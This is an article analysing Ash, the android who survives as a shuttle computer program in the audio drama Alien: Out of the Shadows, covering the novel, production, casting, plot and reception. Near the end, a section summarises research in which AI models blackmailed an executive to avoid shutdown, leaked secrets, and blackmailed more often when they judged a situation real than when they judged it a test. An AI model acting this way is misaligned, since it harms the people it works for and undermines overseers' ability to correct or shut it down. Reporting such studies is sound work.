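# Ash as a Ship's Computer in the Audio Drama Alien: Out of the Shadows

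## What is Alien: Out of the Shadows, and who is Ash?

*Alien: Out of the Shadows* is a full-cast science fiction horror audio drama that the audiobook company Audible released on 26 April 2016. Dirk Maggs, a British radio producer, adapted and directed it from Tim Lebbon's 2014 novel of the same name. Both versions are set between the first two films of the *Alien* series, Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979) and James Cameron's *Aliens* (1986). The heroine is Ellen Ripley, the only human survivor of the first film. Her enemies are the aliens and Ash, an android who was destroyed by Ripley and her crewmates in that film but who survives as a program in the computer of her escape shuttle.

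### Ash in the 1979 film

In *Alien*, Ian Holm plays Ash, the science officer of the *Nostromo*, a commercial towing ship returning to Earth with a crew of seven. Ash is quiet, logical and strict about the rules of Weyland-Yutani, the company that employs the crew. Weyland-Yutani also owns Ash, who is a synthetic, the series' word for an android that can pass as human. The others don't know this, only that he replaced their regular science officer two days before the ship left its last port.

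Weyland-Yutani sent Ash to bring back an alien organism. According to Fandom's *Special Order 937*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, people at the company partly decoded a transmission from a distant moon, LV-426, and learned that they would probably find a highly aggressive life form there. They chose the *Nostromo* to collect a specimen and told only Ash. His instruction, Special Order 937, made returning the organism for analysis "priority one", put every other consideration second, and ended with the words "Crew expendable."

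Ash carries out most of this order without touching anyone. The ship's computer, which the crew call Mother, picks up the transmission and wakes them from hypersleep, the suspended state in which people in the series survive long voyages. Ash reminds them that under their contracts they must investigate any sign of intelligent life or lose their whole share of the profits. When Ripley works out that the signal is probably a warning and not a call for help, Ash persuades her that going after the search party to tell them is pointless. One of that party, Kane, comes back with a creature clamped to his face, and Ripley, then the senior officer aboard, refuses to break quarantine. Ash opens the door anyway, apparently out of pity. He then ignores the engineer Parker, who keeps urging him to freeze Kane. When a young alien bursts out of Kane's chest at dinner, Ash tells the others not to touch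 it.

Each of these acts has an innocent explanation at the time, and Ash's post gives him the authority to do most of them. The contract clause matters as much as the order. According to Fandom, the company added the clause in 2101, some years after drawing up its first secret orders for synthetics, and this made commercial crews more likely to encounter situations where those orders applied. In 2122, the crew of the *Nostromo* thinks the signal is a coincidence.

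The alien grows to full size and kills two more of the crew, including the captain. Ripley, now in command, questions Mother and reads the order. Ash tries to choke her with a rolled-up magazine, but Parker and the navigator, Lambert, rescue her. A blow from a canister knocks off Ash's head, revealing that he is an android, and a cattle prod stops his body. The three reconnect the head to ask how to kill the alien, and Ash tells them they cannot. He calls it a "perfect organism" and admires it as "a survivor, unclouded by conscience, remorse, or delusions of morality." His last words are "You have my sympathies." Ripley disconnects him and Parker burns the remains.

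Scott told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the revelation in this scene was pivotal because the filmmakers had to be careful about how much of the creature they showed. A second threat, on screen since early in the film, could drive part of the story while the alien stayed out of sight.

By the end of the film Parker and Lambert are dead and Ripley has blown up the *Nostromo*. She escapes in its shuttle, the *Narcissus*, with the ship's cat, throws the alien out into space and puts herself into hypersleep. The idea that part of Ash went with her comes from the novel and the drama, and nothing in the film suggests it.

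### Fifty-seven years adrift

*Aliens* opens with a salvage team finding Ripley's shuttle, the *Narcissus*, after it has drifted for 57 years. In that film, she has slept the whole time. Lebbon's pitch for his novel on the writing blog terribleminds starts from those 57 years and adds, "But she wasn't always asleep." He wakes her after 37 years, in 2159, when the shuttle docks with a mining ship called the *Marion*.

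A story set between *Alien* and *Aliens* must put Ripley back into the shuttle for another 20 years or so, and, as Cinema Sentries' *Book Review* pointed out, she must wake with no memory of the story's events. Anyone who has seen *Aliens* therefore knows that she will live.

The setting also limits what Ripley can know. In Stefan Blitz's *Author Tim Lebbon Discusses ALIEN*, Lebbon said he thought of the book as a sequel to *Alien* more than a prequel to *Aliens*, since his Ripley had "only ever seen and fought one alien." She has also knowingly dealt with only one synthetic, who tried to kill her. She doesn't meet Bishop, a synthetic who proves trustworthy, until *Aliens*.

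### The novel and its trilogy

20th Century Fox, the studio behind the films, approached the publisher Titan Books about a set of three new *Alien* novels, Lebbon told Blitz, and Titan asked him, James A. Moore and Christopher Golden to write them. Lebbon needed little persuading, as he had pitched an *Alien* novel years before to an earlier publisher, Dark Horse, which then stopped producing them, he recalled in Ginger Nuts of Horror's *Horror Author Interview* (2014).

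In Bunce's *The Alien Interview*, Lebbon said Fox provided a very basic outline of about a page per novel, and each author had to build his own ideas around it. Lebbon's book had to include Ripley and take place between the first two films, but the plot, setting and new characters were his own work. Fox approved his proposal and had only a few notes on the finished manuscript. He rewatched the films and used more or less only them as source material.

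It is less clear who thought of bringing back Ash. Lebbon says Fox chose the period and required him to use Ripley. He told Bunce that the novel also had "one or two other characters readers might also recognise", but did not say whether they came from the studio's page or from him.

Titan published Lebbon's *Alien: Out of the Shadows* on 28 January 2014. It was the first *Alien* novel in more than five years, according to Aaron Percival, who reviews for the fan site AvPGalaxy as Corporal Hicks (2014). Moore's *Sea of Sorrows* followed, and Golden's *River of Pain* completed the set in November (Corporal Hicks, *Christopher Golden Interview*, 2014).

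The three books are loosely linked. Moore's takes place centuries later, and its hero, Decker, is a descendant of Ripley whom the company forces to join a team of mercenaries at an old excavation. In its blurb, Penguin Random House describes a living alien as the thing the company "wants most in the universe", so the motive behind Special Order 937 still drives the company. Bunce noted that the publisher was marketing Lebbon's story as canon, meaning part of the series' official history that later films could not ignore. This constrained the novel because everything that happened to Ripley had to be consistent with the opening of *Aliens*.

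### The audio production

Maggs came to the project from the BBC. In the Audible interview *Who Is This Dirk Maggs, And Why Does He Rule So Hard?*, he recalled working his way up there from studio technician to producer. When he applied for a post in the comedy department, he had to bring programme ideas. One was a birthday tribute to Superman in the form of a trial, with Lex Luthor prosecuting and Lois Lane for the defence. The novelist Douglas Adams heard of that programme and the Superman serials that followed, and asked for Maggs to adapt the last three *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* novels for radio. Contracts delayed the work for a decade, and Maggs finished it after Adams's death.

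Maggs calls his productions "audio movies". He lays out his scripts like screenplays and first writes the film he would like to see, then works out how to make it intelligible in sound alone. He estimates that this second step changes about a tenth of the script. He also does most of the jobs himself, including adapting the text, directing the actors and adding the effects.

For *Out of the Shadows*, Fox gave him existing sound effects, as did Creative Assembly, the studio that made the video game *Alien: Isolation* (2014). He made the rest, including the sound of an alien dying, for which he remembers mixing a tiger, a badger and a pig. James Hannigan composed the music. Corporal Hicks (2016), reviewing the drama for AvPGalaxy, heard elements of the original film, *Alien: Isolation* and another game, *Aliens vs. Predator*, combined with Hannigan's own material.

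The casting also drew on the series. Laurel Lefkow, who takes over Ripley from Sigourney Weaver, had a part in *Aliens vs. Predator*. Andrea Deck had played Ripley's daughter Amanda in *Alien: Isolation*, and Mac McDonald had appeared in *Aliens*. The best-known cast member was Rutger Hauer, who had played the renegade android in Scott's *Blade Runner* and replaced Holm as Ash. Sci-Fi Bulletin announced the production in *Rutger Hauer to meet the Xenomorphs!*, using the series' formal name for the aliens.

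| Character | Position | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Ripley | Survivor of the *Nostromo* | Laurel Lefkow |
| Ash | Program in the shuttle's computer | Rutger Hauer |
| Chris Hooper, "Hoop" | Chief engineer of the *Marion*, later in command | Corey Johnson |
| Baxter | Bridge officer | Matthew Lewis |
| Sneddon | Science officer | Kathryn Drysdale |
| Lachance | Pilot | Mac McDonald |
| Kasyanov and Garcia | Medical staff | Andrea Deck and Regina Brandolino |
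| Powell and Welford | Engineers | Abdul Salis and Nathan Osgood |
| Mother and the *Marion*'s computer | Ships' computers | Tom Alexander |

The drama was released on 26 April 2016, the first "Alien Day", a marketing event that Fox's consumer products division had announced that March. The date, which Americans write 4/26, refers to the moon LV-426. Daily Dead (2016) reported plans for film screenings, a trivia contest and replicas of Ripley's Reebok shoes. The drama was on the list of new products, and Fox used Ash as well as the aliens to sell it, promising "an intense struggle between human and artificial intelligence" in the announcement printed in BroadwayWorld's *Fan Focused Social Media Event ALIEN DAY to Launch This April* (2016).

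Until then the series had existed in audio only as readings of the film novelizations, Corporal Hicks noted. The drama runs for about four and a half hours. Women Write About Comics' *Alien: Out of the Shadows Audible Drama* lists it at 4 hours 31 minutes, and Sci-Fi Bulletin lists it at 4 hours 29 minutes. Audible reissued it on 7 December 2018 as a serial of ten episodes, each around half an hour long. Jeff Harding recorded a conventional audiobook of Lebbon's unabridged novel in 2016. Maggs cut and altered the story for the drama, and some of his largest changes concern Ash.

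### The premise

In both versions, the crew of the *Marion* mine trimonite, the hardest material known, on LV-178, a stormy planetoid with aliens lying dormant in its caverns. Two dropships flee the mine with aliens loose among the passengers, and one crashes into the *Marion*. The captain dies, and Hoop takes command of a ship that is falling out of orbit. In an early chapter of Lebbon's novel, the pilot explains that the collision wrecked too many thrusters for him to correct the fall, and Hoop says the nearest rescue is two years away. The other dropship, the *Samson*, docks intact, but the crew seal it shut because there are aliens inside. Then Ripley arrives in her shuttle, the *Narcissus*. By the second episode of the drama, according to Audible's summaries of Lebbon and Maggs's *Alien: Out of the Shadows* (2016), the orbit is decaying faster than anyone expected and the crew have only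 days before they burn up in the atmosphere. The *Narcissus* could carry them away, but it has no usable fuel. To fetch a spare fuel cell from the mine, the crew must open the *Samson*, deal with the aliens inside, and fly it back down to the planetoid.

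## What does Ash do to Ripley and the crew, and how?

Ash and the crew of the *Marion* both need a fuel cell from the mine before Ripley's shuttle, the *Narcissus*, can leave. Ash has brought the shuttle to the mining ship to collect a living alien for the company, but he needs somebody to carry the new cell aboard and fit it. Much of his scheme, in both the novel and the drama, is to let the crew do what they already have reason to do, and he interferes only through machines he can access.

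### From the *Nostromo* to the *Marion*

Ash sent part of his programming to the *Narcissus* before Ripley and her crewmates destroyed his body, according to Fandom. Audible's summary of Lebbon and Maggs's *Episode 2* (2016) calls the upload his "AI routines", and Hauer, in Den of Geek's *Rutger Hauer interview*, compared the character to "a memory stick". The copy still has Ash's mission and his knowledge of Ripley, but it has lost his post as science officer and the authority that post gave him on the *Nostromo*.

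Ash must have made the copy while he still passed for human, or at the latest while his severed head was answering questions. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the film, where the alien stows away on the *Narcissus* and Ripley throws it into space. If Ash was already running the shuttle, he let his only specimen go. Perhaps he had not yet taken over its systems, or perhaps Ripley could still overrule him from the controls. Both explanations are guesses, since the copy isn't part of Scott's film.

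In Fandom's account, he then kept the shuttle drifting for 37 years, until he picked up the *Marion*'s distress call and changed course to meet it. In the novel, the collision had wrecked the mining ship's long-range antenna, so the crew could send only a local call, according to the plot summary on Biblioteca Virtual Fandom, a fan-run library site. The *Narcissus* happened to be close enough to receive it. Ash controlled where Ripley went and, presumably, when she woke. He knew there were aliens where the call came from, while she was asleep and knew neither the year nor the destination.

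### Ripley finds him

Ripley discovers Ash soon after docking in both versions (in the second episode of the drama), so Ash loses the secrecy he had on the *Nostromo*. Yet the crew leave him running, and Ripley and Hoop don't set out to disable him "once and for all" until *Episode 10*, the last of Audible's serial. One listener complained in a review on Audible's site that Ripley had too much of a "Just go with it" attitude, especially about stopping Ash.

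The plot suggests a practical reason for leaving Ash alone. He is inside the computer that flies the *Narcissus*, the only ship that can get the crew home. In the novel, the shuttle has only one hypersleep pod, so they plan to take six-month turns in it and hope to reach inhabited space before they die of old age. They would depend on the shuttle's computer for decades, so they have to be careful about what they delete from it.

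Ash meanwhile spreads to other ships. In the drama's version of his boast to Hoop, quoted by Women Write About Comics, he claims to be in the *Samson* and the *Marion* as well as the *Narcissus*, where he says he is "deeper and more entrenched than any of its former programs". The obvious route is the docked shuttle's link to the larger ship, though that too is an inference.

Control of the *Marion*'s computers matters because the crew know their ship mainly through its instruments, which Ash can later tamper with. An early chapter by Lebbon, set before Ash arrives, shows this reliance. After the collision, the pilot, Lachance, reads the damage off his screens because that is quicker than going to look. Bulkhead doors have closed to keep the air in. Baxter, the bridge officer, cannot raise the *Samson* by radio and finds it by switching to a camera in a docking bay.

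The reviewer Corporal Hicks liked what Lebbon did with Ash near the end of the novel but wished there had been more of it. He wanted Ash to transfer between computers more often and play a bigger part on the planetoid.

### The mine

In the novel, the crew open the *Samson* and attack the four aliens inside with mining tools. Welford, Powell and Garcia die, and one alien escapes into the *Marion*.

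Ash occupies the ship's computers, but the full-grown specimen now aboard is little use to him. He cannot catch it, and the only place on the *Narcissus* to keep it for a long voyage is a pod made for a human. An embryo would be far easier to take home, because it would be inside a person who could walk aboard and lie down in the pod. The eggs that could supply one are in the mine, where the crew are already going for the fuel cell.

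In *Episode 5* (Lebbon and Maggs, 2016), Ash is "keeping a remote eye" on the party as they search the mine. By *Episode 6* (Lebbon and Maggs, 2016), the party have begun to suspect that someone is manipulating them.

In the novel, Ash sabotages the elevator, which plunges to the lowest level, where the miners first came across the aliens. According to Biblioteca Virtual Fandom's summary, the elevator is wrecked, so the party has to cross the mine on foot to reach another one. On the way they find a hive and a huge buried spacecraft. The aliens drive them into the ship, which is full of eggs.

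This suits Ash very well, but his method was reckless. The fall could have killed everyone, leaving nobody to bring back the fuel cell. He must have judged that enough of them would survive, or cared less about the risk than a careful planner should. He drops the crew where the aliens are likely to herd them, but he doesn't command the aliens, which have purposes of their own. Corporal Hicks compared the aliens' hunting in the novel to that of the raptors in *Jurassic Park*.

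Ash also knows about the queen, the alien that lays the eggs, though he has not yet seen one and has no obvious way of knowing. The reviewer Corporal Hicks listed this among his small complaints about the drama. It is probably a slip, since the films do not introduce a queen until *Aliens*.

Ash gathers intelligence more deliberately in Lebbon and Maggs's *Episode 7* (2016), where he tracks down Ripley's daughter, Amanda, while Ripley is being hunted underground. Audible's summary describes this as "valuable leverage for his own mission". Ripley has just learned that she has missed more than thirty years of Amanda's life, and she badly wants information about her, which Ash can give, withhold or invent. Amanda is still alive in 2159, since Ripley hears in *Aliens* that she died at 66, about two years before Ripley's rescue.

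How he finds her is less clear. Women Write About Comics describes his messages as "drifting into nothingness", so he does not seem to be in touch with anyone at home. If he isn't, he is probably reading records stored in the *Marion*'s computers.

### Sneddon

In the buried ship, a facehugger, the creature that plants an alien embryo in its victim, attaches itself to Sneddon, the science officer. It comes off and she seems to recover. According to Audible's summary of Lebbon and Maggs's *Episode 8* (2016), Ripley has to tell the others that they must abandon Sneddon at the mine or risk the birth of an alien on their ship. They take her with them. According to a fan encyclopedia's entry on the medic Kasyanov, copied on BreezeWiki, Kasyanov refuses to leave anyone behind, even Sneddon.

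Ash now has his embryo without having touched anyone, because the crew brought it up from the planetoid out of loyalty to a colleague. He had relied on the same loyalty when he let Kane back aboard the *Nostromo*.

According to Fandom's account of the novel, Ash now plans to arrange the deaths of everyone except Sneddon. He hopes she will then go into hypersleep on the *Narcissus* so that he can deliver her and the embryo to Earth. The shuttle's single pod is enough for this plan. He may not have to kill the others himself, because the *Marion* is about to burn up and he would only need to keep them off the shuttle.

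In the film Ash would not freeze Kane, but in the audio drama he wants to freeze Sneddon. She might well agree, since hypersleep would presumably delay the embryo's development and give her a chance of surgery at home.

But the plan depends on people who have no reason to help him. Someone must fit the fuel cell before the deaths begin. Sneddon must stay alive, reach the shuttle in time and choose to get into the pod. It also helps if she does not know what Ash wants, but in Lebbon and Maggs's *Episode 9* (2016), she and Ripley talk during a quiet moment on the flight back to the *Marion*, and Ash's motives come out.

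Back on the *Marion*, the stowaway alien attacks. In the novel it kills Lachance. Sneddon goes after it, corners it in a hold and blows herself up as her own embryo starts to break out, destroying both specimens on the ship. Ash can interfere with a lift or a door, but he can't control Sneddon, who is dying and has decided how to die. The survivors have already set a spare fuel cell to overload in the mine and watched the mine explode.

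### The medical pod

With no alien to deliver, Ash decides to travel on with Ripley alone, more because of his years in the shuttle than because of Special Order 937. The crew were useful to him while he wanted the fuel cell, but now Hoop and Kasyanov are in the way.

The *Marion*'s medical pod, which performs automatic surgery on whoever lies in it, gives Ash his most direct way to act on a person's body. Hoop and Kasyanov put the wounded Ripley in first, and in the novel she comes out treated. Kasyanov then gets in for her own injuries, and Ash takes over the controls. According to BreezeWiki, he kills her by cutting her throat with a laser scalpel in the novel and by cutting her open alive with several lasers in the drama. Ash may have spared Ripley on purpose, which would fit his new plan, or he may not yet have gained control of the pod when she was in it.

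Ripley also loses her memory in this pod, and accounts conflict over who is responsible. In the novel, nightmares in which the aliens kill Amanda torment her throughout. She begs to forget what has happened, and Hoop reluctantly agrees. But one listener who reviewed the drama on Audible was moved by the moment "When Ash forced Ripley's memory to be wiped in the med pod".

Corporal Hicks, who reviewed both versions, is the better source. He wrote that the drama "keeps the same solution" and objected only that Maggs had cut most of the build-up, leaving the nightmares unmentioned until the last third or so. He also called the adaptation very faithful and named Ash's larger speaking role as the most notable change. If Maggs had turned Ripley's own choice into an assault by Ash, Hicks would very likely have mentioned it.

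The evidence favours Ripley having asked to forget in the drama as well, but the listener's mistake, if it is one, is understandable. The drama trims her nightmares, which gives her less visible reason to ask, and Ash attacks someone through the same machine in the same part of the story. He would also have a motive, since if Ripley forgot the *Marion*, she would forget what he did there.

### The virus and the docking release

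Hoop carries the unconscious Ripley to the *Narcissus* and puts her into hypersleep with the cat. In the novel, he also wipes Ash from the computer with a virus. Ash had not expected this to work. Women Write About Comics quotes a speech in which he asks Hoop whether "a third rate virus program" can really affect him. Hauer told Den of Geek that the character talks as if he were playing chess and says he has never lost, and then "he fails at some point".

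Ash's claim to be everywhere was partly true, but it did not save him. A copy on the *Marion* would burn up with the ship, and Hoop had just cleaned the only computer that could take Ash to Earth. But if Ash was telling the truth about having got into the *Samson*, some part of him may still be on that ship, which Hoop boards at the end of the novel.

After Ash has gone, Hoop finds that Ash's last trick was to sabotage the shuttle's automatic docking release, so somebody must launch the shuttle from the *Marion*'s side. Hoop steps back onto the *Marion*, sends Ripley off and escapes in the *Samson*, which has neither hypersleep nor a faster-than-light drive. He watches the *Marion* break up, opens a bottle of bourbon and records a distress call.

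Biblioteca Virtual Fandom calls the sabotage "a final act of defiance", but Ash must have arranged it before the virus reached him, and it would have served his plan if he had survived. The shuttle could not leave unless someone stayed behind, and Ripley was asleep, so Hoop had to stay. Ash had needed other people to do physical tasks for him throughout the story, and his sabotage forced Hoop to do this one by hand from outside the shuttle.

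### Could a 37-year-old program do all this?

A reader commenting on Corporal Hicks's review of the novel said that Ash's return made him sigh. He argued that after 37 years of technical progress, ordinary antivirus software should have made the old program harmless. This Is Horror's *Audiobook Review* found Ash's continued existence in the drama "entirely rational and even logical". The reviewer, Simon Kurt Unsworth, called Ash a "puppetmaster" but did not explain why a newer ship couldn't keep him out.

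The novel's ending supports the reader's point, because Hoop finally uses a virus against Ash and it works. But age alone proves less than the reader supposes. Much antivirus software compares programs with a list of known threats, and the copied mind of a secret company synthetic is unlikely to be on one. The *Marion* was also in very poor condition when Ash got there, with a damaged hull, dead officers and a crew who had aliens to deal with. It is believable that he got in, but harder to believe that people who knew about him from the start would let him stay connected to their ship while they went down the mine, even if they were afraid to touch the shuttle.

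Other details cause more problems for the plot. The crew's rota and Ash's plan for Sneddon both depend on the *Narcissus* having a single pod, but Corporal Hicks pointed out that it has two in the film. Biblioteca Virtual Fandom adds that the harpoon gun Ripley fired at the alien is still wedged in the shuttle's door at the start of *Aliens*, so nobody can have opened the door since she fired it.

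A commenter on Corporal Hicks's review of the drama asked why the inquiry in *Aliens* never mentions the detour, even though the shuttle had a flight recorder. One possible explanation is that Ash, who had run the shuttle's computer for 37 years, falsified its records. Another is that Hoop's virus destroyed them along with him.

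## How does the drama give a program a character, and what does he want?

In Lebbon's novel, Ash has no voice. Ripley types to him and reads his answers on a screen. That would hardly work in audio, since somebody would have to read the screen aloud. If Ripley did, listeners would hear all Ash's words in her voice, and he could take part only when she was at the keyboard. Maggs gave him his own voice and a much bigger part, so that Ash can also talk when nobody else in the story is listening.

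### What the listener hears

Maggs uses this freedom to make Ash partly a narrator. Corporal Hicks compared Ash to a "dungeon master", the person in a tabletop role-playing game who describes the world to the players and controls the monsters. The comparison fits because Ash tells the listener what is happening while interfering in it himself.

A narrator also helps with an old problem in audio drama, where characters have to explain what they can see. In his review for This Is Horror, Unsworth made fun of victims who describe a monster's teeth and claws while it charges, but he thought Maggs mostly avoided this. Ash has access to the ships' systems and is in no danger from the aliens, so he can pass on information without shouting. Unsworth described Ash's scenes as "a quiet space in the middle of all the chaos", where he hatches his schemes.

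The novel keeps Ash's thinking better hidden. Sci-Fi Bulletin's review mentions a third point of view besides Ripley's and Hoop's, and says part of the pleasure is working out how it can exist. It doesn't say whose it is, but Ash is the obvious candidate. A reader can still miss how much he is doing. That Film Blog (2015) at first thought Ash had been tacked on and "had no effect on the story", and was "gobsmacked" when Lebbon revealed the whole plan.

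The drama trades much of that surprise for suspense. The listener learns that Ash is watching about an episode before the crew begin to suspect that someone is manipulating them. In the mine scenes, the listener can then fear both that an alien may be round the corner and that Ash may have arranged for the crew to go that way.

Ash's larger part took some of the time that might have gone to the miners, so the program has more of an inner life than several of the people he helps to kill. Maggs was fitting a novel of about 350 pages into four and a half hours, and Women Write About Comics complained that the drama leaves no time to know or care about anyone except Ripley.

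### A borrowed voice

Ash no longer sounds like Ian Holm, who played him in the 1979 film. The drama attributes the change to equipment. According to Corporal Hicks, Ash speaks through a voice synthesizer made by a company called Seegson, and according to Fandom, his voice changed because he had uploaded himself into a Seegson terminal.

Seegson, a poorer rival of Weyland-Yutani, comes from the video game *Alien: Isolation*, in which Ripley's daughter Amanda goes to a run-down Seegson space station for news of her mother. Seegson's androids, the Working Joes, have rubbery faces and flat, polite voices, and could not be mistaken for humans. The game came out in October 2014, nine months after Lebbon's novel, so the explanation must have been added for the drama. Corporal Hicks took the scattered references to Seegson and the Working Joes partly as Maggs's thanks to the game's makers.

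The Seegson hardware is a neat joke on Ash, who once passed for human among the people he lived with and now has to use a cheap competitor's machine. It might explain why his voice is different, but not why Hauer's Ash is far more expressive than a Working Joe. He also plainly has something on his mind, unlike the ordinary computer on the *Marion*, which shows how a machine in this world usually talks. Sci-Fi Bulletin quotes one of the announcements that Maggs added: "Welcome to the bridge; thank you for visiting the bridge".

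The sound effects Maggs borrowed from the game also connect Ash's new surroundings with his old ones. PC Gamer's *Seeing with your ears* reports that Fox gave the game's developers the original effects from *Alien*, transferred from eight-track tape into a single session covering the whole film. The recordings were not good enough to copy directly, but the developers wanted to get as close to the film as possible. A listener can therefore recognise the kind of ship Ash used to serve on before anyone describes it. This is useful because Ash, the main villain, has no body, and the ship's equipment is the nearest thing he has to one.

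### Hauer's account

Hauer had never acted in audio before. He told Den of Geek that on film he did not have to make every word audible, but a listener has only the voice, so "there's no point in mumbling". He had to work hard to speak clearly, and he hated that the effort made him feel he was acting.

He dealt with the part largely by "cutting down things", because he wanted to tell the audience "just enough so they can take it on". He also thought that Ash "speaks a funny language". Being Dutch, and "a bit of an alien myself", gave him some freedom in how he spoke it.

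Hauer said he had no idea who Ash was. He called every character he played an illusion, and this one "as close as you can get to an illusion". But he described a clear change in Ash, who begins as "a mind made by some doll maker", evolves during the long voyage and comes to feel loneliness, "which makes no sense. He's a program." Hauer particularly remembered the line "When I imagine looking at the Earth from this far away, I feel something."

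The line is better for being vague about the feeling. Ash can't see the Earth from where he is and has no obvious use for imagining it. What he feels sounds like homesickness, though he doesn't call it that. In the film he praised the alien for being unhindered by conscience or remorse, but now he has found a feeling in himself that his mission did not require.

### Roy Batty

Roy Batty, the android Hauer played in *Blade Runner* (1982), is a replicant, a manufactured being almost impossible to tell from a human. He has a lifespan of four years and comes back to Earth to demand more life from the man who designed him. Scott told the *Los Angeles Times* that "grand ideas evolve" and that Batty was the next step after Ash, the company robot in *Alien*.

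According to Hauer, Scott had asked him for anything he could think of that was "more human than human". Hauer gave Batty a sense of poetry and shortened Batty's dying speech, as he later cut Ash's lines. He reasoned that someone whose batteries are failing has no time for a long speech, so he kept two lines of the script and dropped about twenty. The night before the last day of shooting, he wrote the line about moments lost "like tears in rain".

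The casting therefore encourages listeners to expect feelings from Ash that Holm's version never showed. Corporal Hicks heard Hauer's "own poetic nature" in the part, but an Audible editor, recommending the company's own production, heard the same "staccato disconnect" that Holm had brought to the role. Both may be right about different scenes, since Ash has to sound like the old company android and also like someone the journey has changed.

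The two androids' stories are nearly opposite. Batty has too little time. He goes home to confront his maker and kills him, but at the end he saves the man sent to kill him. Ash has far too much time and wants to bring a gift home. Near the end of his story, he is still killing people who are in his way.

Hauer compared Ash's loneliness to the voice-over that Harrison Ford recorded for *Blade Runner* as Deckard, the policeman who hunts replicants. As Hauer remembered it, Deckard asks what is wrong with him because he feels something. Hauer thought the voice-over was terrible. He also believed that Deckard was a machine. On that view, both narrators are artificial and puzzled to find that they have feelings.

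### The company's servant

The simplest explanation of Ash's behaviour is that he is still following Special Order 937, which put the return of the alien above the lives of the crew and which nobody has cancelled. Hauer said Ash's ambition was "to bring something home to his makers". Women Write About Comics describes him as a reminder that "the true enemy is, and always has been, the corporation". On this reading, the blame lies with the people who valued a specimen above a crew and gave the task to a machine that would not object.

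The later history of the series supports this. In *Aliens*, the company's representative, Burke, tells the marines that the synthetic on Ripley's last voyage malfunctioned. Bishop, himself a synthetic, adds that Ash's model was always "a bit twitchy". The company finds it convenient to blame the machine, but Ash had done what it told him to do on the *Nostromo*. Fandom also describes a later story in which the company wants to use the alien against a rebel movement on a space station. It puts a copy of Ash's mind into a combat android and trusts him to look after its interests, so his employers, at least, did not think he had disobeyed them.

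We can't learn from that copy what happened to the Ash who spent 37 years on the *Narcissus*. His last actions are hard to explain as service, because he kills Kasyanov and plans to continue with Ripley even though no specimen is left to take home.

Ash wants to keep Ripley alive. If he were silencing witnesses only to protect Weyland-Yutani, as a loyal company agent might, he would have killed her first, because she is the most dangerous witness. She read the order herself on the *Nostromo*, and forgetting the *Marion* would not make her forget that.

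### Thirty-seven years alone

Fandom, citing the end of the novel, says that Ash was "apparently driven insane" by his years of drifting. Corporal Hicks also heard him descend into "digital madness" in the drama, so the idea comes from both versions.

Ash's situation would be cruel for anything that could feel it. Ripley slept through the 37 years, but Ash controlled the shuttle and had nobody to talk to. Nobody seems to have answered his messages. The humans in the story also suffer from isolation. Adventures in SciFi Publishing's *Book Review* (2014) quotes Lebbon's line from the novel that Ripley and Hoop "were both cursed by distance and time". They can at least talk to each other about the children they left behind.

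Ash's boast that he has never lost also suggests that his judgement has suffered. By the time he meets the *Marion*, he has lost his body, his post and the alien he was sent to collect. He may have made the copy before the fight on the *Nostromo* and so not remember being beaten, or he may regard any game he survives as unfinished. He may also be bluffing, which would be sensible when an engineer is about to delete him. Still, he seems to believe much of the boast, since he is wrong about the virus.

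Ash is hard to call mad because he plans so capably, even when he has to use people who already distrust him. If he is insane, it shows mainly in what he thinks of himself and of Ripley. Hauer used the word "evolves" for the change in Ash, while Corporal Hicks wrote "descends". Ash's speech about feeling something could support either word, depending on whether the listener thinks a program ought to have feelings.

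### Ripley

The oddest of Ash's motives is his interest in Ripley. According to Fandom, he kept a diary in the shuttle's computers, though it is unclear from the entry whether the diary appears in the novel, the drama or both. In the diary, he respects her courage and tenacity, and after about thirty years alone he longs to talk to her. By the end, he imagines that they have an intimate connection.

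Ash imagines a bond with Ripley that she doesn't share. She was asleep for nearly all the time they spent together, and when she wakes she regards him as an enemy.

Ash's respect for Ripley is not very reassuring either. Fandom compares it with his admiration for the alien, another survivor, but he planned to hand that creature to a laboratory. If he values Ripley in the same way, he may care more about possessing her than about her happiness. He would control the *Narcissus*, and would probably decide when she woke and when they could have their conversation.

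He also treats Ripley badly while he still has a mission. In the novel he drops her down a mine shaft with the others, and in the drama he traces her daughter, Amanda, for "leverage", according to the episode summary by Lebbon and Maggs. That means he wants to use Amanda against Ripley, whereas someone who cared about Ripley might have looked for Amanda to give her news.

### What the ending settles

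The order offers one way to reconcile Ash's loyalty with his attachment to Ripley. It made all other considerations "secondary" but did not forbid them. As long as he can hope for a specimen, Ash puts Ripley second, risks her life and looks for ways to control her. Once the last specimen is gone, nothing ranks above her, and he acts on what he wants for himself.

This explains the ending better than obedience alone, and it divides the blame between Ash and the company. The company is responsible for the mission, and so for most of what Ash does to the crew. But no order required him to kill Kasyanov after the specimens were gone, and he seems to have done that for his own sake.

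It is less clear from the ending whether Ash is mad. Almost all the evidence for his feelings comes from Ash himself, who lied to the crew of the *Nostromo* for as long as he lived among them. But he gains nothing by confessing loneliness in a diary or in unanswered messages, and an agent reporting to his employers would do better to leave it out. His loneliness is probably sincere, though the bond he builds on it is false. Hoop's virus removes him while Ripley is unconscious and cannot tell him so.

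### Ash and real AI agents

Researchers have since put real AI models in situations that partly resemble Ash's. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as office assistants in invented companies. The models had harmless business goals and could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In other tests, some models leaked secrets when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even without a threat to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to succeed, and they knew of no such case in actual use. Claude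 Opus 4 also blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was a test (6.5%). Ash's employer had told him in writing that people were expendable, while these models had no such instruction and acted against the companies they were working for. They also had only a few emails to react to, whereas Ash had spent 37 years alone with one of the people concerned.

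## How was the drama received, and what came after it?

Most critics liked the drama, and several thought Hauer's Ash was the best thing in it. They disagreed mainly about whether Ripley belonged in the story and whether wiping her memory was a fair way to get her out of it.

### Hauer's notices

In his review for This Is Horror, Unsworth wrote that casting Hauer was Maggs's "masterstroke". He found this Ash "subtle, terrifying and yet surprisingly moving", and thought Hauer's presence turned an excellent production into one people really ought to hear. Paul Simpson, who gave the drama 10 out of 10 for Sci-Fi Bulletin, heard menace in Ash's "coldest, most neutral statements". He also thought speech added something to Ash's dealings with Ripley.

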